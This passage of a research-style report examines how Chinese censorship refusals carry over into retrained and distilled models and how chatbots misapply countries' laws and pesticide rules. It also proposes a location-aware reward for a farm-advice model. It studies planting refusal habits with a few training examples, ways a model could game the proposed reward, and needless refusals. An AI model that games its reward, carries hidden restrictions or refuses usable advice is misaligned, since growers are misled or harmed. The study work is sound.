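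A newer national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It repeats the figures of 10,000 keywords and weekly updates, but in an appendix marked "for reference". Its main text requires providers to check what users type with keywords, classification models and other means. For models that run on a user's device, it calls for regular updates to the keyword library whenever the device is online.

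Providers use these lists to filter training data and to check a model's inputs and outputs. Neither document prescribes a reward function, but both tell providers to treat the safety of a model's answers as a main measure of quality during training, and to fix problems through methods that include reinforcement learning. A restriction that starts on a keyword list can therefore end up in the model's parameters.

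Once the habit is in the model's parameters, a weekly update to the keyword list no longer changes it. A provider that deletes a keyword on Monday can update its filter the same day, but the model will keep avoiding the subject until the provider retrains it. A company in Japan that downloaded the model last year gets neither the new filter nor the new parameters. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) also distinguishes filters, which affect only the provider's own service, from restrictions in the parameters, which are in every copy. Its tests could not fully separate the two, but they showed that even openly downloadable Chinese models were more likely to refuse a request about political activity in China than the same request about another country.

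### Chinese restrictions in models built elsewhere

In *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) measured whether such restrictions survive when companies in another country retrain a model. They asked 25 models, in Chinese, 300 politically sensitive questions from a test set published by a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University. They then searched the answers for phrases such as "I cannot answer" or "as an AI language model". The 17 Chinese models refused or hedged on 40.7 per cent of the questions, and four of Meta's Llama models did so on 5.8 per cent.

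Three Japanese companies had built four other models on Alibaba's Qwen and trained them further on Japanese text. The detected refusal rates were 0, 0, 11 and 35.7 per cent, an average of 11.7 per cent. The model with the highest rate came close to the Chinese average, and another answered a question about Taiwan by citing the Constitution of the People's Republic of China. Ito and Takaguchi could not tell why only two of the four had lost the refusals.

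Models also refuse questions for reasons other than Chinese rules. Many of the 300 questions asked for help with something harmful, such as spreading false information, and one Llama model refused or hedged on 21.3 per cent of them. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta's Oversight Board found models from four American companies were more than twice as likely to refuse to criticise governments that restrict political speech as to refuse to criticise governments in freer countries. A refusal by a Japanese model is therefore weak evidence of a Chinese rule unless the model it was built on refuses the same question.

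The models in the Japanese study are now old, but some newer models still have such restrictions. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 per cent of requests involving harmless political claims, but with only 18 per cent when the claims were critical of China. The claims critical of China had appeared in mainstream Western reporting and human rights documents. The drop was less than 10 percentage points for ten of the 19 models tested.

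Companies can also pass on a model's habits through distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected 10,030 questions that DeepSeek's R1 would not answer properly, although three models from other companies had not flagged them as harmful. R1 usually answered with a stock statement in favour of the Chinese government. DeepSeek had distilled R1 into six smaller models using about 800,000 examples. Those models refused or gave stock answers to only 0.15 to 0.30 per cent of the questions, so almost none of the restriction had carried over.

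Naseh and colleagues then showed that a few restricted answers in the training data can be enough to pass on the habit. They added 30 of R1's restricted answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 examples for teaching a Qwen model to reason. The resulting model gave restricted answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan (95.5 per cent). With only ten added examples, the rate was 82 per cent, or 98.5 per cent if all ten contained the same refusal. The model also gave more restricted answers on other political subjects, but its scores in mathematics and science held up well, so a developer who checked only those scores would not have noticed the problem.

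In this experiment, less than 3 per cent of the training examples were enough to pass on the restriction. DeepSeek's own distilled models probably escaped it because their 800,000 examples included very few answers of this kind. If pesticide advice spreads the same way, a few dozen old answers recommending chlorothalonil could have a disproportionate effect, even in a large dataset.

A restriction can also affect questions unrelated to its purpose. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the accounts of Kweichow Moutai, a Chinese state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. There were only 18 lasting refusals in 23,736 attempts by Chinese models, and some may have come from the providers' filters rather than the models.

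### How well later training removes a habit

The best evidence that retraining works comes from R1-1776, a version of R1 that the AI search company Perplexity trained further to remove the restrictions. Perplexity identified about 300 restricted topics and assembled 40,000 questions about them in several languages. When Naseh and colleagues put their 10,030 questions to the retrained model, it refused none of them and gave no stock answers. The two Japanese models with no detectable refusals also suggest that a habit can disappear, perhaps without anyone trying to remove it.

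Other tests found that the restrictions were harder to remove. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, had models list subjects they might refuse to discuss, then checked each one with several requests. A smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1-1776 seemed free of Chinese political restrictions, but the refusals returned after quantisation, which stores the parameters less precisely to save memory. Perplexity's training may have suppressed the restrictions without fully removing them. Users often quantise models to run them on cheaper machines, so a developer who tests only the unquantised version could miss a habit that users will encounter.

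The same method found politically restricted topics in DeepSeek's own 70-billion-parameter distilled model, for which Naseh and colleagues had measured a rate of only 0.15 per cent. The two results are compatible because a large set of questions shows how often a restriction appears, while a search for forbidden topics can find one that appears rarely.

Counting refusals can also make a removal look more successful than it was. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) examined answers to 32 politically sensitive questions in Chinese. Qwen answered them, but reviewers found official government framing in 94 per cent of its answers. Six of the eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered the conversation when asked the same questions in Chinese.

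Newer models seem to be moving in this direction. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures. Two older Chinese models refused 9.0 and 11.1 per cent of the questions, while the newest, GLM-4.6V-Flash, refused only 0.1 per cent. But a low refusal rate did not mean accurate answers, as all the models, including those from outside China, failed to convey the expected facts about politically sensitive images 77 to 92 per cent of the time.

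In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues looked for this subtler kind of influence in models from ten companies, some of which had built on Chinese models. They found some official Chinese framing in every company's models and report that developers struggled to remove it. Their study is qualitative, so it shows that traces remained but not how often users would see them.

Later training can also remove rules that a developer wants to keep. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) reports that every model tested became worse at recognising discriminatory content after distillation from R1. Similarly, retraining a farming model to stop recommending chlorothalonil could weaken its advice about protective gear.

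A model that stops giving the old answer may still give a wrong one. R1-1776 answered all the restricted questions, but when GPT-4.1 compared its answers with those Naseh and colleagues had managed to get from the original R1, it judged the original's more accurate 58 per cent of the time. A farming model that has stopped recommending chlorothalonil to Spanish growers might likewise switch to mancozeb, which the EU has also withdrawn.

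## What audits of trained models show, and how to trace a rule to the reward

Several studies have found that language models sometimes apply one country's rules to a question that names no country, and that models that advise farmers sometimes recommend chemicals that official sources do not support. The studies measured how often these errors occur but could not identify the cause. A model can learn American law or old pesticide advice from its pretraining text as well as from a reward function, and the wrong answer looks the same either way. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to train copies of one model with different rewards and compare their advice.

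### Which country's rules a model assumes

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, wrote 60 short prompts on subjects where rules differ between countries, such as unemployment insurance and protection against discrimination. None of the prompts named a country. They put each prompt, in English and in Chinese, to four models from American developers and three from Chinese developers. Each model answered with no added instruction, with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and with an instruction to give a single answer, which produced 2,520 answers in total. An annotator who could not see which model had written each answer recorded which country's rules it used, or that it compared several countries or kept to general principles. A second annotator rechecked 150 answers and agreed on 83 per cent.

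When the models had to give a single answer, 74.5 per cent of the answers in English assumed US rules and 53.3 per cent of those in Chinese assumed China's. The table compares these results with those from the condition with no added instruction.

| Developers | Language | US rules, no instruction | US rules, single answer | Chinese rules, no instruction | Chinese rules, single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
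| American | English | 29.2% | 69.6% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| American | Chinese | 0.8% | 0.0% | 42.9% | 58.8% |
| Chinese | English | 16.1% | 81.1% | 7.8% | 0.6% |
| Chinese | Chinese | 1.1% | 5.6% | 61.7% | 46.1% |

The language of the question mattered far more than the developer's country. When the Chinese models had to give a single answer in English, they used US rules even more often than the American models did. If these defaults came mainly from rules that developers had built into their rewards, the Chinese models should have leaned towards Chinese law in both languages. The result fits better with an influence from pretraining, since much of the English text on the web comes from the United States. But this is weak evidence, because Chinese developers may also have trained on American models' answers or used American models as graders.

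The instruction to give a single answer also made the models commit to one country more often, although it did not indicate where the user lived. The share of answers that relied on one country's rules rose from 37 to 76 per cent for the American models and from 44 to 72 per cent for the Chinese models, compared with no added instruction. A reward could have a similar effect during training. For example, the word list for the crop-disease model Agri-R1 gives points for naming particular pesticides and none for explaining that the choice depends on the country.

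The annotators recorded only which country an answer assumed, not whether its account of the law was correct or current, so these percentages are not error rates. US rules are also the right ones for an American user. The prompts were bare phrases, whereas a real user might mention a city or a currency. But Wang and Suresh cite a sign of the problem in practice. During the 2026 tax season, the magazine CanadianSME described accountants correcting AI-generated advice that applied US tax rules to Canadians.

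In *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) collected English questions that people had put to chatbots and used them to test GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Gemini 3.1 model. They counted an answer as a failure if it defaulted to American laws, institutions or norms when nothing in the question pointed to a country. The failure rate was 9.13 per cent without web search and 13.13 per cent with it. These rates are probably lower than Wang and Suresh's because most of the questions did not depend on a country's rules. Only 247 of the 3,077 questions in the collection were about law, and a model has little reason to assume a country when asked, for example, about foods high in protein.

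Web search gives a model access to local sources, but it significantly improved only the Gemini model. A search for "tenant rights" that names no country may return more American pages. Failures increased overall with search, but Ceron and colleagues tested only whether search reduced them, so they did not establish that the increase was more than chance. They used another model, GPT-5.4 mini, to judge the answers. In a check across all their criteria, human annotators agreed with 87 per cent of the failures it reported, and it found 75 per cent of the failures they had found.

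### Knowing the law but not where it applies

A model that gives the wrong country's rule may still have learned the right one. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) examined this in *CROSSLEX*, using 6,149 questions about the law of China, California and Germany. In one case, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China the contract may depend on a guardian's approval, in California the minor may be able to cancel it, and in Germany the contract may need a legal representative's consent before or after the purchase.

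In the simplest questions, the model had to give the outcome in one named jurisdiction. In others, it had to choose the correct combination of outcomes for all three jurisdictions. In the hardest, it had to match each jurisdiction to an outcome from a pool of possible ones.

| Model | Outcome in one named place | Correct combination for three places | Each outcome matched to its place |
|---|---|---|---|
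| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 99.1% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1% | 97.0% | 27.6% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models can recognise the right legal outcomes and still match them to the wrong places. Some of the failures may have another cause. Swapping two places would have left the third correct, but GPT-5.6 matched each place correctly only 47 to 51 per cent of the time, hardly more often than it matched all three. So when it failed, it usually seems to have got all three wrong, which may point to trouble with the format of the task. Llama's errors look more like confusion between legal systems, since it was right about California 78 per cent of the time and about China only 42 per cent.

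The near-perfect scores in the first column are also partly due to how Yang and colleagues chose the questions. They kept a question only if three other models agreed on its answer and the supporting law, which removed many questions that current models find hard. Even so, the scores suggest that models know much of the well-documented law and can apply it when the question names the place. Pesticide approvals are likely to be harder because they change more often and people write less about them.

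### Chemical advice to farmers

Tests of farming models have mostly compared their advice with an official or expert source rather than checking whether a grower may lawfully follow it. In *KrishokChat*, Reza, Nimi and Shahid (2026) built a collection of farming questions in Bengali from 284 official publications in Bangladesh. For questions about treatment, they recorded every chemical and dose in the source passage and checked models' answers against that record. They tested five general models and one they had trained on the collection on about 350 treatment questions. When the models answered from memory, between 1.73 and 15.90 per cent of their answers contained chemical content that the source did not support. When they received the source passage, the range was 4.05 to 7.00 per cent.

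Ranking the models only by how rarely they gave unsupported chemical content from memory would have put the least useful model first. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rate, 1.73 per cent, but gave a correct treatment only 12 per cent of the time. A Gemini 2.5 model had the highest rate and also gave the most correct treatments. With the source passage, Llama was correct 31 per cent of the time, but its rate of unsupported chemical content rose to 5.49 per cent.

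None of these figures measures whether the advice is legal. An answer counts as unsupported if it recommends a fungicide that is legal in Bangladesh but missing from the source passage, and it counts as correct if it recommends one that the government banned after publishing the passage.

To prepare its training data, Digital Green, an organisation behind the farm-advice service Farmer.Chat, had experts review answers to farmers' questions and exclude any that recommended banned pesticides (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026, *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*). The team trained models on facts from the approved answers, then had another model rewrite the facts as friendly advice with safety precautions. On 200 pesticide questions, this system contradicted the experts' facts at a rate of 1.4 per cent, compared with 3.2 per cent for the original models.

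Those rates correspond to about three and six contradictions, so the difference could easily be due to chance, and Singh and colleagues call it preliminary. A contradiction could also be a wrong dose or a badly timed spray, and they give no separate count of answers that named banned pesticides.

Old documents may explain some of the bad advice that chatbots give about herbicides. For GROW's *Battle of the Bots*, four weed scientists asked 24 questions of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and ExtensionBot, a chatbot that draws on material from the US public farm-advice service. On herbicide labels, the three general chatbots scored 19 to 33 per cent and ExtensionBot scored 43 per cent. Michael Flessner, one of the testers, thought the many versions of each label online had probably contributed to the errors, since only the label on the container counts.

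But the scientists did not trace any error to an old label, and most of the faults they describe were omissions or misreadings. For example, when they asked whether clethodim can control grass in alfalfa, all four chatbots correctly answered yes, but none covered important details, such as the grasses it does not control, and none told the grower to read the label.

UC Weed Science, a University of California blog, gives a more direct example of misplaced and outdated advice. Its author asked ChatGPT how to control armyworms, a caterpillar pest, in California rice. ChatGPT suggested some insecticides that were not used in California or not used against armyworms, and others that were no longer on sale. This informal test of one chatbot shows that such errors occur, but not how often.

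### Looking for a count of unlawful recommendations

No study appears to have counted how often general chatbots recommend banned or unregistered pesticides. The nearest result, from Ghana, is in *Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). The study had models respond to 1,240 simulated pest reports and checked each answer against rules on matters such as registered active substances and the waiting period before harvest. An answer passed only if it met every rule. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano passed in 62 per cent of cases and a small open model in 44 per cent.

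Li and colleagues do not separately report the share of GPT-5.4 nano's answers that recommended an unregistered pesticide. It could be anywhere from 0 to 38 per cent, because one broken rule was enough to fail an answer. They used a model to judge the answers, after checking that it could identify reports that Ghanaian farm advisers had corrected. It identified 16 of 19. But the corrections included adding local brand names and exact dilutions, so this check does not establish how well the model identifies an unregistered product.

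When the models could look up regional pesticide rules in a database, their pass rates rose to 83 and 68 per cent, so many of the failures were probably due to missing knowledge. The database would probably have helped less if training had given the models a strong habit of naming certain products regardless of the rules.

### The sesame crop lost in Anhui

Bad chemical advice from a chatbot led to a crop failure in 2026, but the case did not involve an outdated rule. 凤凰网安徽's *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how a 67-year-old farmer named Wu asked a chatbot in July for a plan to control weeds and insects in a sesame field. The chatbot was Doubao, according to 百姓关注's *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026). Its plan included fomesafen, a herbicide for soybeans. Wu sprayed 150 mu, about 10 hectares, and the seedlings died overnight.

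Spraying fomesafen over a whole field of sesame would have been a mistake in any country and any year, and nobody has shown that a reward function contributed to the app's advice to do so. Customer service staff said that the app combines public information from the web, and that they would try to find the source of the error. Small print above the conversation warned that answers might be wrong, but Wu had never noticed it. Checking a pesticide register for fomesafen's permitted crops might still have prevented the loss.

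Anyone who counts such incidents should check the original reports. In the OECD's database of AI incidents, the AI-written summary for *AI-Generated Pesticide Advice Destroys 150 Acres of Sesame in Anhui* gives the area as 150 acres instead of 150 mu, which is six times the true area.

### Why these audits cannot identify the reward

Wang and Suresh acknowledge that their audit cannot separate the influence of pretraining data from that of feedback in later training. Translation and hidden instructions that a provider adds for users in a particular place could also have affected the answers. The farming studies have the same limitation. Testing a larger number of finished models would give a better estimate of how often they apply the wrong rule, but it would not explain why they do.

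Comparing Agri-R1 with the Qwen model it is based on would help narrow down the cause. But if Agri-R1 named the fungicide chlorothalonil more often, the cause could still be its training instructions or another part of the reward. OpenAI's investigation of the goblins in ChatGPT left a similar doubt. SafeWorld, a project on local laws and customs, aimed to improve models' answers, not to trace their errors to a reward.

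### Training one model with three lists

A suitable experiment would train several copies of one base model, changing only the pesticide list in the reward. Agri-R1 is a convenient choice because it is small and its code and data are public. One group would train with the original list. Another would train with an equally long list of fungicides that growers in a different country, such as Spain, may use on the same crops. The remaining copies would train with no pesticide list.

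The experiment needs the Spanish list because any list of pesticides might lead a model to name more chemicals. If the experiment compared only the original list with no list, chlorothalonil might become more common for that reason alone. The table uses invented figures to show how researchers could interpret the results. Each is the share of answers that recommend chlorothalonil to a grower in Spain in 2026.

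| Original list | Spanish list | No list | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 10% | The original list doubled an existing tendency |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | The tendency comes from pretraining or from training that all the copies share |
| 20% | 20% | 10% | Rewarding any pesticide names makes the model recommend more pesticides |
| 20% | 5% | 10% | Each list moves the model towards its own names |

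The analysis should focus on substances that appear on only one list, since those on both, perhaps azoxystrobin, cannot show which list had an effect. Before training, the model should also produce the names on each list about equally often. Otherwise, a Spanish list full of rare names might seem to have no effect, and a name that already appears in nearly every answer would have little room to become more common.

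After training, every copy would answer the same questions in versions that differ only in country and date. One version might read: "Today is 1 June 2026. I grow tomatoes in Spain. What should I spray for early blight?" Another would replace Spain with Ohio. A third would change the date to 1 April 2019, when a Spanish grower could still use chlorothalonil if Spain had authorised a product for tomatoes. The fourth would leave out the country. All four should be in English, because Wang and Suresh's results suggest that changing the language can also change the country a model assumes.

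These versions would show whether a model uses the details in the question. If it recommends chlorothalonil equally often in all four, the place and date have no visible effect on its advice. If it avoids chlorothalonil for Spain in 2026 but recommends it when the question names no country, it has probably learned the European rule, and the reward may have changed only its default. That would be less serious, but it would still matter because many growers do not mention where they live.

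### What to count in the answers

The main measure would be the share of answers that recommend at least one substance the grower could not lawfully use on that crop, in that place and on that date. Two people should check each answer against the register as it stood on the stated date, without knowing which list the model trained on. Neither a warning against chlorothalonil nor a statement that growers used it in the past would count as a recommendation. When a question names no country, there is no single answer to what is lawful, so the checkers would instead record whether the model assumed a country and whether it told the grower which one.

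Researchers would also need to count needless refusals, because a model can avoid every unlawful recommendation by recommending nothing. Llama 3.1 8B kept its rate of unsupported chemicals low in KrishokChat in much the same way. A refusal is needless if the answer offers no usable advice even though a lawful treatment exists and the question gives the crop, place and date. Telling the grower how to find an authorised product in the national register would not count as a refusal, but telling them only to consult an expert would.

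A program could measure the use of listed words by counting how many answers contain a name from each list. It should count both lists for every model, including the copies trained with neither. This measure is closest to what the reward scores, so it should change first. If a model uses more listed words but makes no more unlawful recommendations, it may be putting the names in warnings or recommending them only where they are legal.

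### How many answers the experiment needs

Suppose 10 per cent of answers are unlawful without the list and 20 per cent with it. The usual thresholds are a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference that does not exist and an 80 per cent chance of detecting one that does. The number of independent answers needed in each group is then approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.09 + 0.16)}{0.01} \approx 196$$

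where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates. About 200 answers per group would therefore be enough for each version of the question. Smaller differences need many more. Telling 10 per cent from 15 per cent takes about 680 answers per group, and telling Singh and colleagues' 1.4 per cent from their 3.2 per cent would take nearly 1,100, more than five times as many as their 200 questions.

Three lists allow three comparisons, and each one adds a chance of a false alarm. Researchers could choose one main comparison in advance, such as the original list against the Spanish list for growers in Spain in 2026. If they treated all three equally, a standard correction would raise the requirement to about 260 answers per group.

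The answers must also be independent. Ten answers to the same question tend to resemble one another, so they provide less information than answers to ten different questions. If each question has $m$ answers and the correlation between them is $\rho$, then $n$ answers are worth only

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 20 questions, ten answers to each and a correlation of 0.5, the 200 answers are worth about 36. A better design would use 200 different questions about various crops and diseases, with one answer to each from every model. Wang and Suresh dealt with the same problem in their analysis by resampling whole models and prompts instead of treating all 2,520 answers as independent.

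Two copies of a model trained with the same reward can also end up with different habits by chance, because they train on different random samples of their own answers. With only one copy per list, a difference could come from the list or from an unusual training run. Three copies per list would be a reasonable minimum, and the effect should appear consistently across them. Agri-R1's training took 98 hours on four processors, so nine runs of that length, one after another, would take about 37 days. Training only on the questions about treatments, which are all the experiment needs, could shorten this considerably.

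Even a clear result would directly apply only to a small model and one kind of reward. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on a commercial model whose training data and rewards are secret, but its developer could.

### Testing the reward without training a model

Testing only the reward takes far fewer resources. Researchers write pairs of answers to the same question that have the same length, structure and general advice but recommend different products, one lawful for the grower and one unlawful. They score both answers with the reward function and count how often the lawful one scores higher. If the reward favours neither kind of answer, the lawful one should score higher in about half the pairs that do not tie. About 200 such pairs are enough to tell a rate of 60 per cent from an even split.

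Changing the country in the question shows whether the reward takes account of place. Suppose one answer recommends azoxystrobin and the other chlorothalonil, and that both are lawful on tomatoes in Ohio but only azoxystrobin is lawful in Spain. For a question $x_c$ from country $c$, the margin is

$$m(c) = r(x_c,\, y_{\text{azoxystrobin}}) - r(x_c,\, y_{\text{chlorothalonil}})$$

where $r$ is the reward and $y$ is the answer. A reward that follows the law should give a clearly positive margin for Spain and a margin near zero for Ohio. Agri-R1's word list gives both answers 0.3 points for their pesticides, so the margin is zero in both places. The invented rubric for early blight, which treats chlorothalonil or mancozeb as essential, gives the azoxystrobin answer 0.72 and the chlorothalonil answer 1.00 if they are otherwise equally good. Its margin is therefore −0.28 in both places, which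 penalises the lawful answer in Spain and an equally lawful alternative in Ohio. Changing the date instead of the country would test for outdated rules in the same way.

If the grader is a language model, researchers should score each pair several times and include some pairs of identical answers to measure random variation. They should also vary which products appear in the lawful answers. If every lawful answer named azoxystrobin, a reward that happened to be higher for answers containing that word would seem to follow the law.

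Hand-written pairs can miss problems that appear in the answers a model writes. Azoxystrobin and chlorothalonil tie on Agri-R1's word list, but a model that usually names chlorothalonil together with mancozeb would earn 0.45 for the pair, compared with 0.3 for azoxystrobin alone. Researchers can have the untrained model write a group of answers to each question, mark which ones are unlawful, and calculate the advantages that GRPO would assign. If the unlawful answers have a positive average advantage, training on this reward would at first make them more likely. The test needs no training run, so a developer could repeat it whenever the reward or the law changes.

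## Making the reward depend on the place

Agri-R1's word list gives an answer about tomato blight the same score for a grower in Spain as for one in Ohio, because the grower's location is not an input. Developers could add the place and date as inputs and have the grader look up what the grower may legally use. The lookup is easy to program, but finding out where the grower is and deciding which local laws a model should follow are harder.

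### Adding a register lookup

Write the reward as $R(q, a, p, t)$, where $q$ is the question, $a$ the answer, $p$ the place and $t$ the date. A lookup in the register, $L(c, p, t)$, takes the crop $c$ and returns the set of active substances that growers may use on it in that place on that date. If $N$ is the set of substances the answer recommends, the pesticide part of the score could be

$$R_{\text{pesticide}} = \begin{cases} 0.6 \times \dfrac{|N \cap L|}{|N|} & \text{if the answer recommends at least one substance} \\[2ex] 0.3 & \text{if it recommends none but points to the register} \\[1ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

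The fraction is the share of recommended substances that the register permits. The maximum is still 0.6, as in Agri-R1, but naming a pesticide adds to the reward only if the grower is allowed to use it.

The table rescores the three answers about early blight from the discussion of Agri-R1. It assumes that a grower in Spain may use azoxystrobin on tomatoes but none of the first answer's three substances, and that a grower in Ohio may use all of them except benomyl.

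| What the answer recommends | Score from the word list | Score in Spain | Advantage in Spain | Score in Ohio | Advantage in Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorothalonil, mancozeb and benomyl | 0.6 | 0 | −1.22 | 0.4 | −0.27 |
| Azoxystrobin | 0.3 | 0.6 | +1.22 | 0.6 | +1.34 |
| A product from the national register | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | −1.07 |

For the Spanish grower, training now discourages the answer that scored highest under the word list. For the grower in Ohio, it discourages the referral to the register, because specific lawful advice is available and more useful. The answer with three fungicides scores just below average in Ohio only because it includes benomyl.

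The 0.3 points for referring to the register also determine how sure a model should be that a substance is lawful before recommending it. If the probability that it is lawful is $s$, recommending it earns $0.6s$ on average, which exceeds 0.3 only when $s$ is above one half. Raising the referral score to 0.45 would move that threshold to three quarters. A grower can lose the harvest by following unlawful advice, while a referral takes a few minutes, so a developer has good reason to set the threshold above one half.

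The grader must get the location from the record attached to the training question, not from the answer. Otherwise a model could open its reply to a Spanish grower with "In Ohio, you could use chlorothalonil" and earn full marks under Ohio's rules.

The reward function must also identify which substances the answer recommends. A plain word search would treat "do not use chlorothalonil" as an unlawful recommendation, so a language model should read the answer and pass the recommended names, in standard spellings, to a program that checks the register. *KrishokTech* (Reza, Maria and colleagues, 2026) describes a Bengali farm-advice system that screens questions for high-risk chemicals and other dangers. The system was tested on 85 risky requests with informal, phonetic or indirect wording, such as "parakwat" for the weedkiller paraquat. A screen that recognised only formal spellings caught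 one of the requests, while the system caught all 85 after converting informal words to standard ones.

### One safe substance for every question

A model could exploit this reward by recommending azoxystrobin every time. It would earn the full 0.6 wherever growers are allowed to use azoxystrobin on the crop, even if the plant had a virus or mites. Always recommending it would be bad advice for fungal diseases too, because fungi can become resistant to azoxystrobin when growers use it repeatedly.

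One repair is to include the disease in the lookup, so that $L$ contains only substances permitted against that disease on that crop. Another is to expect two options where the register offers at least two:

$$R_{\text{pesticide}} = 0.6 \times \frac{|N \cap L|}{\max(|N|,\, m)}, \qquad m = \min(2, |L|)$$

Here $m$ is the number of permitted options a complete answer should include. The table gives scores for a disease with at least two permitted treatments.

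| What the answer recommends | Original score | Repaired score |
|---|---|---|
| One permitted substance | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Two permitted substances | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Two permitted substances and one unlawful one | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Nine permitted substances and one unlawful one | 0.54 | 0.54 |

If the register permits only one treatment, naming just that one still earns 0.6. If it permits none, as it should for a plant virus, the formula doesn't work. The full 0.6 should then go to an answer that tells the grower no treatment is permitted and suggests measures such as removing infected plants.

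*SAFEWORLD* (Yin, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar pair of measures for local laws and customs. "Faithfulness" is the share of an answer's cited rules that match the reference, and "coverage" is the share of the reference rules that the answer cites. An answer can score perfectly on faithfulness by citing a single matching rule, but its coverage will be poor if several rules apply.

The last row of the table shows a remaining weakness, which is that an answer with nine lawful substances and one unlawful one scores almost as well as an answer with only lawful ones, even though a grower might pick the unlawful one. Pezego-HITL, the Ghanaian advice system, uses a stricter test that fails an answer if it breaks any rule. As a reward, that test would give zero both to answers with one unlawful substance and to answers with five, so the model would learn nothing when GRPO compares them.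 Developers could start by rewarding the share of lawful substances and switch to the stricter test once most answers have few or no unlawful ones.

A model might also memorise two fungicides that many countries permit. This would do little harm where both are lawful and effective, but the model would not have learned to use the grower's location. The training questions should therefore include crops for which different places permit few or none of the same fungicides.

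### Lawful, safe and unrecorded

A lawful product can still injure someone who sprays it without gloves or at ten times the recommended dose, so the reward needs separate points for the dose, the protective equipment and the waiting period before harvest. Some substances, perhaps including paraquat, are so dangerous that a developer may not want a model to recommend them even where they are lawful. KrishokTech refers questions about applying paraquat to a government call centre before any model drafts an answer.

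A developer could copy this by giving no points, in any country, for substances on a short list of very toxic ones. The reward would then depend on a fixed list again, with some of the faults of Agri-R1's list. But a substance is equally toxic in every country, so this list should stay accurate longer than a list of approvals.

A substance can be unlawful without being dangerous, because approvals also lapse when a manufacturer stops applying for them. The reward should favour an answer that calls such a substance "not authorised" over one that calls it unsafe.

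The register may also be incomplete, especially if developers use a copy. The copy might leave out a temporary exemption or a restriction that applies in only one US state. A lookup that returns only "permitted" or "not permitted" would produce a false rule for each gap. A third result, "unknown", would let developers leave the substance out of the calculation or drop the question from training.

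This gives a model another way to game the reward, since it could name substances that have no record without losing points. Developers could prevent most of this by checking each name against an international list of active substances. A real substance with a missing record would then count as unknown, and an invented name as unlawful.

### Whose rules apply

The lookup needs a place, but many questions don't mention one. The table lists four situations and the answer a reward should favour in each.

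| Place | Example | Answer to reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | "I grow tomatoes in Spain" | Advice under Spanish rules |
| Inferred | The question mentions Almería and prices in euros | Advice under Spanish rules that tells the grower it applies to Spain |
| Unknown | "What should I spray for early blight?" | A question about where the farm is, or advice that is lawful in every likely place |
| Plural | A Peruvian grower sells blueberries in the United States | Advice that meets both countries' rules, with a comparison where they differ |

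If the stated place is too broad, such as "the EU", the model should ask for more detail only if the detail would change the advice.

When a model infers the grower's location, it should state that assumption so that the grower can correct it. A reward could add a tenth of a point for stating where the advice applies, but only if the advice is lawful there. Without that condition, the model could earn the extra reward by adding "in Spain" to a recommendation of chlorothalonil, which is banned there.

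Developers' general guidance on context does not always favour this openness. In October 2026, OpenAI added a subsection called "consider context carefully" to its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. The subsection covers how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people want (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz's commentary, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), summarises the advice as using context without overgeneralising from it, and working it in silently or naturally where possible. Using context silently is convenient when the context is a preference for short answers. But if the context is a remembered address in Spain, the user may be asking on behalf of a cousin in Mexico and would not know that the model had assumed the question was about Spain.

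Clues can also conflict, as when an account is registered in Spain but the question mentions Ohio. KrishokTech handles a similar conflict when a farmer asks about potatoes but attaches a photograph of rice. It asks the farmer to confirm the crop and withholds chemical advice until then. It detected 453 of 454 such conflicts, although 400 of them were artificial, and raised no false alarms on 454 matched questions without a conflict. A reward could favour the same response when locations conflict.

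When a model can't infer the user's location, it may have to ask. KrishokTech asks for the crop whenever a farmer wants a treatment but hasn't named the crop. In a test with 200 questions from farmers, it correctly stopped all 30 that named no crop and let the other 170 through. It doesn't need to ask for the country because it serves only Bangladesh.

To teach a model when to ask, the training system would have to supply the grower's reply, score the final answer, and subtract a small penalty for the extra question. Suppose half the growers who omit their location are in Spain and half are in Ohio, and a model recommends two fungicides that are lawful only in Ohio. It earns 0.6 for the growers in Ohio and 0 for those in Spain, an average of 0.3. If it asks first and then answers correctly, it earns 0.55 after a penalty of 0.05. When the grower has already mentioned Ohio, asking still earns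 0.55, but answering directly earns 0.6. Asking therefore increases the reward only when the model lacks information that matters.

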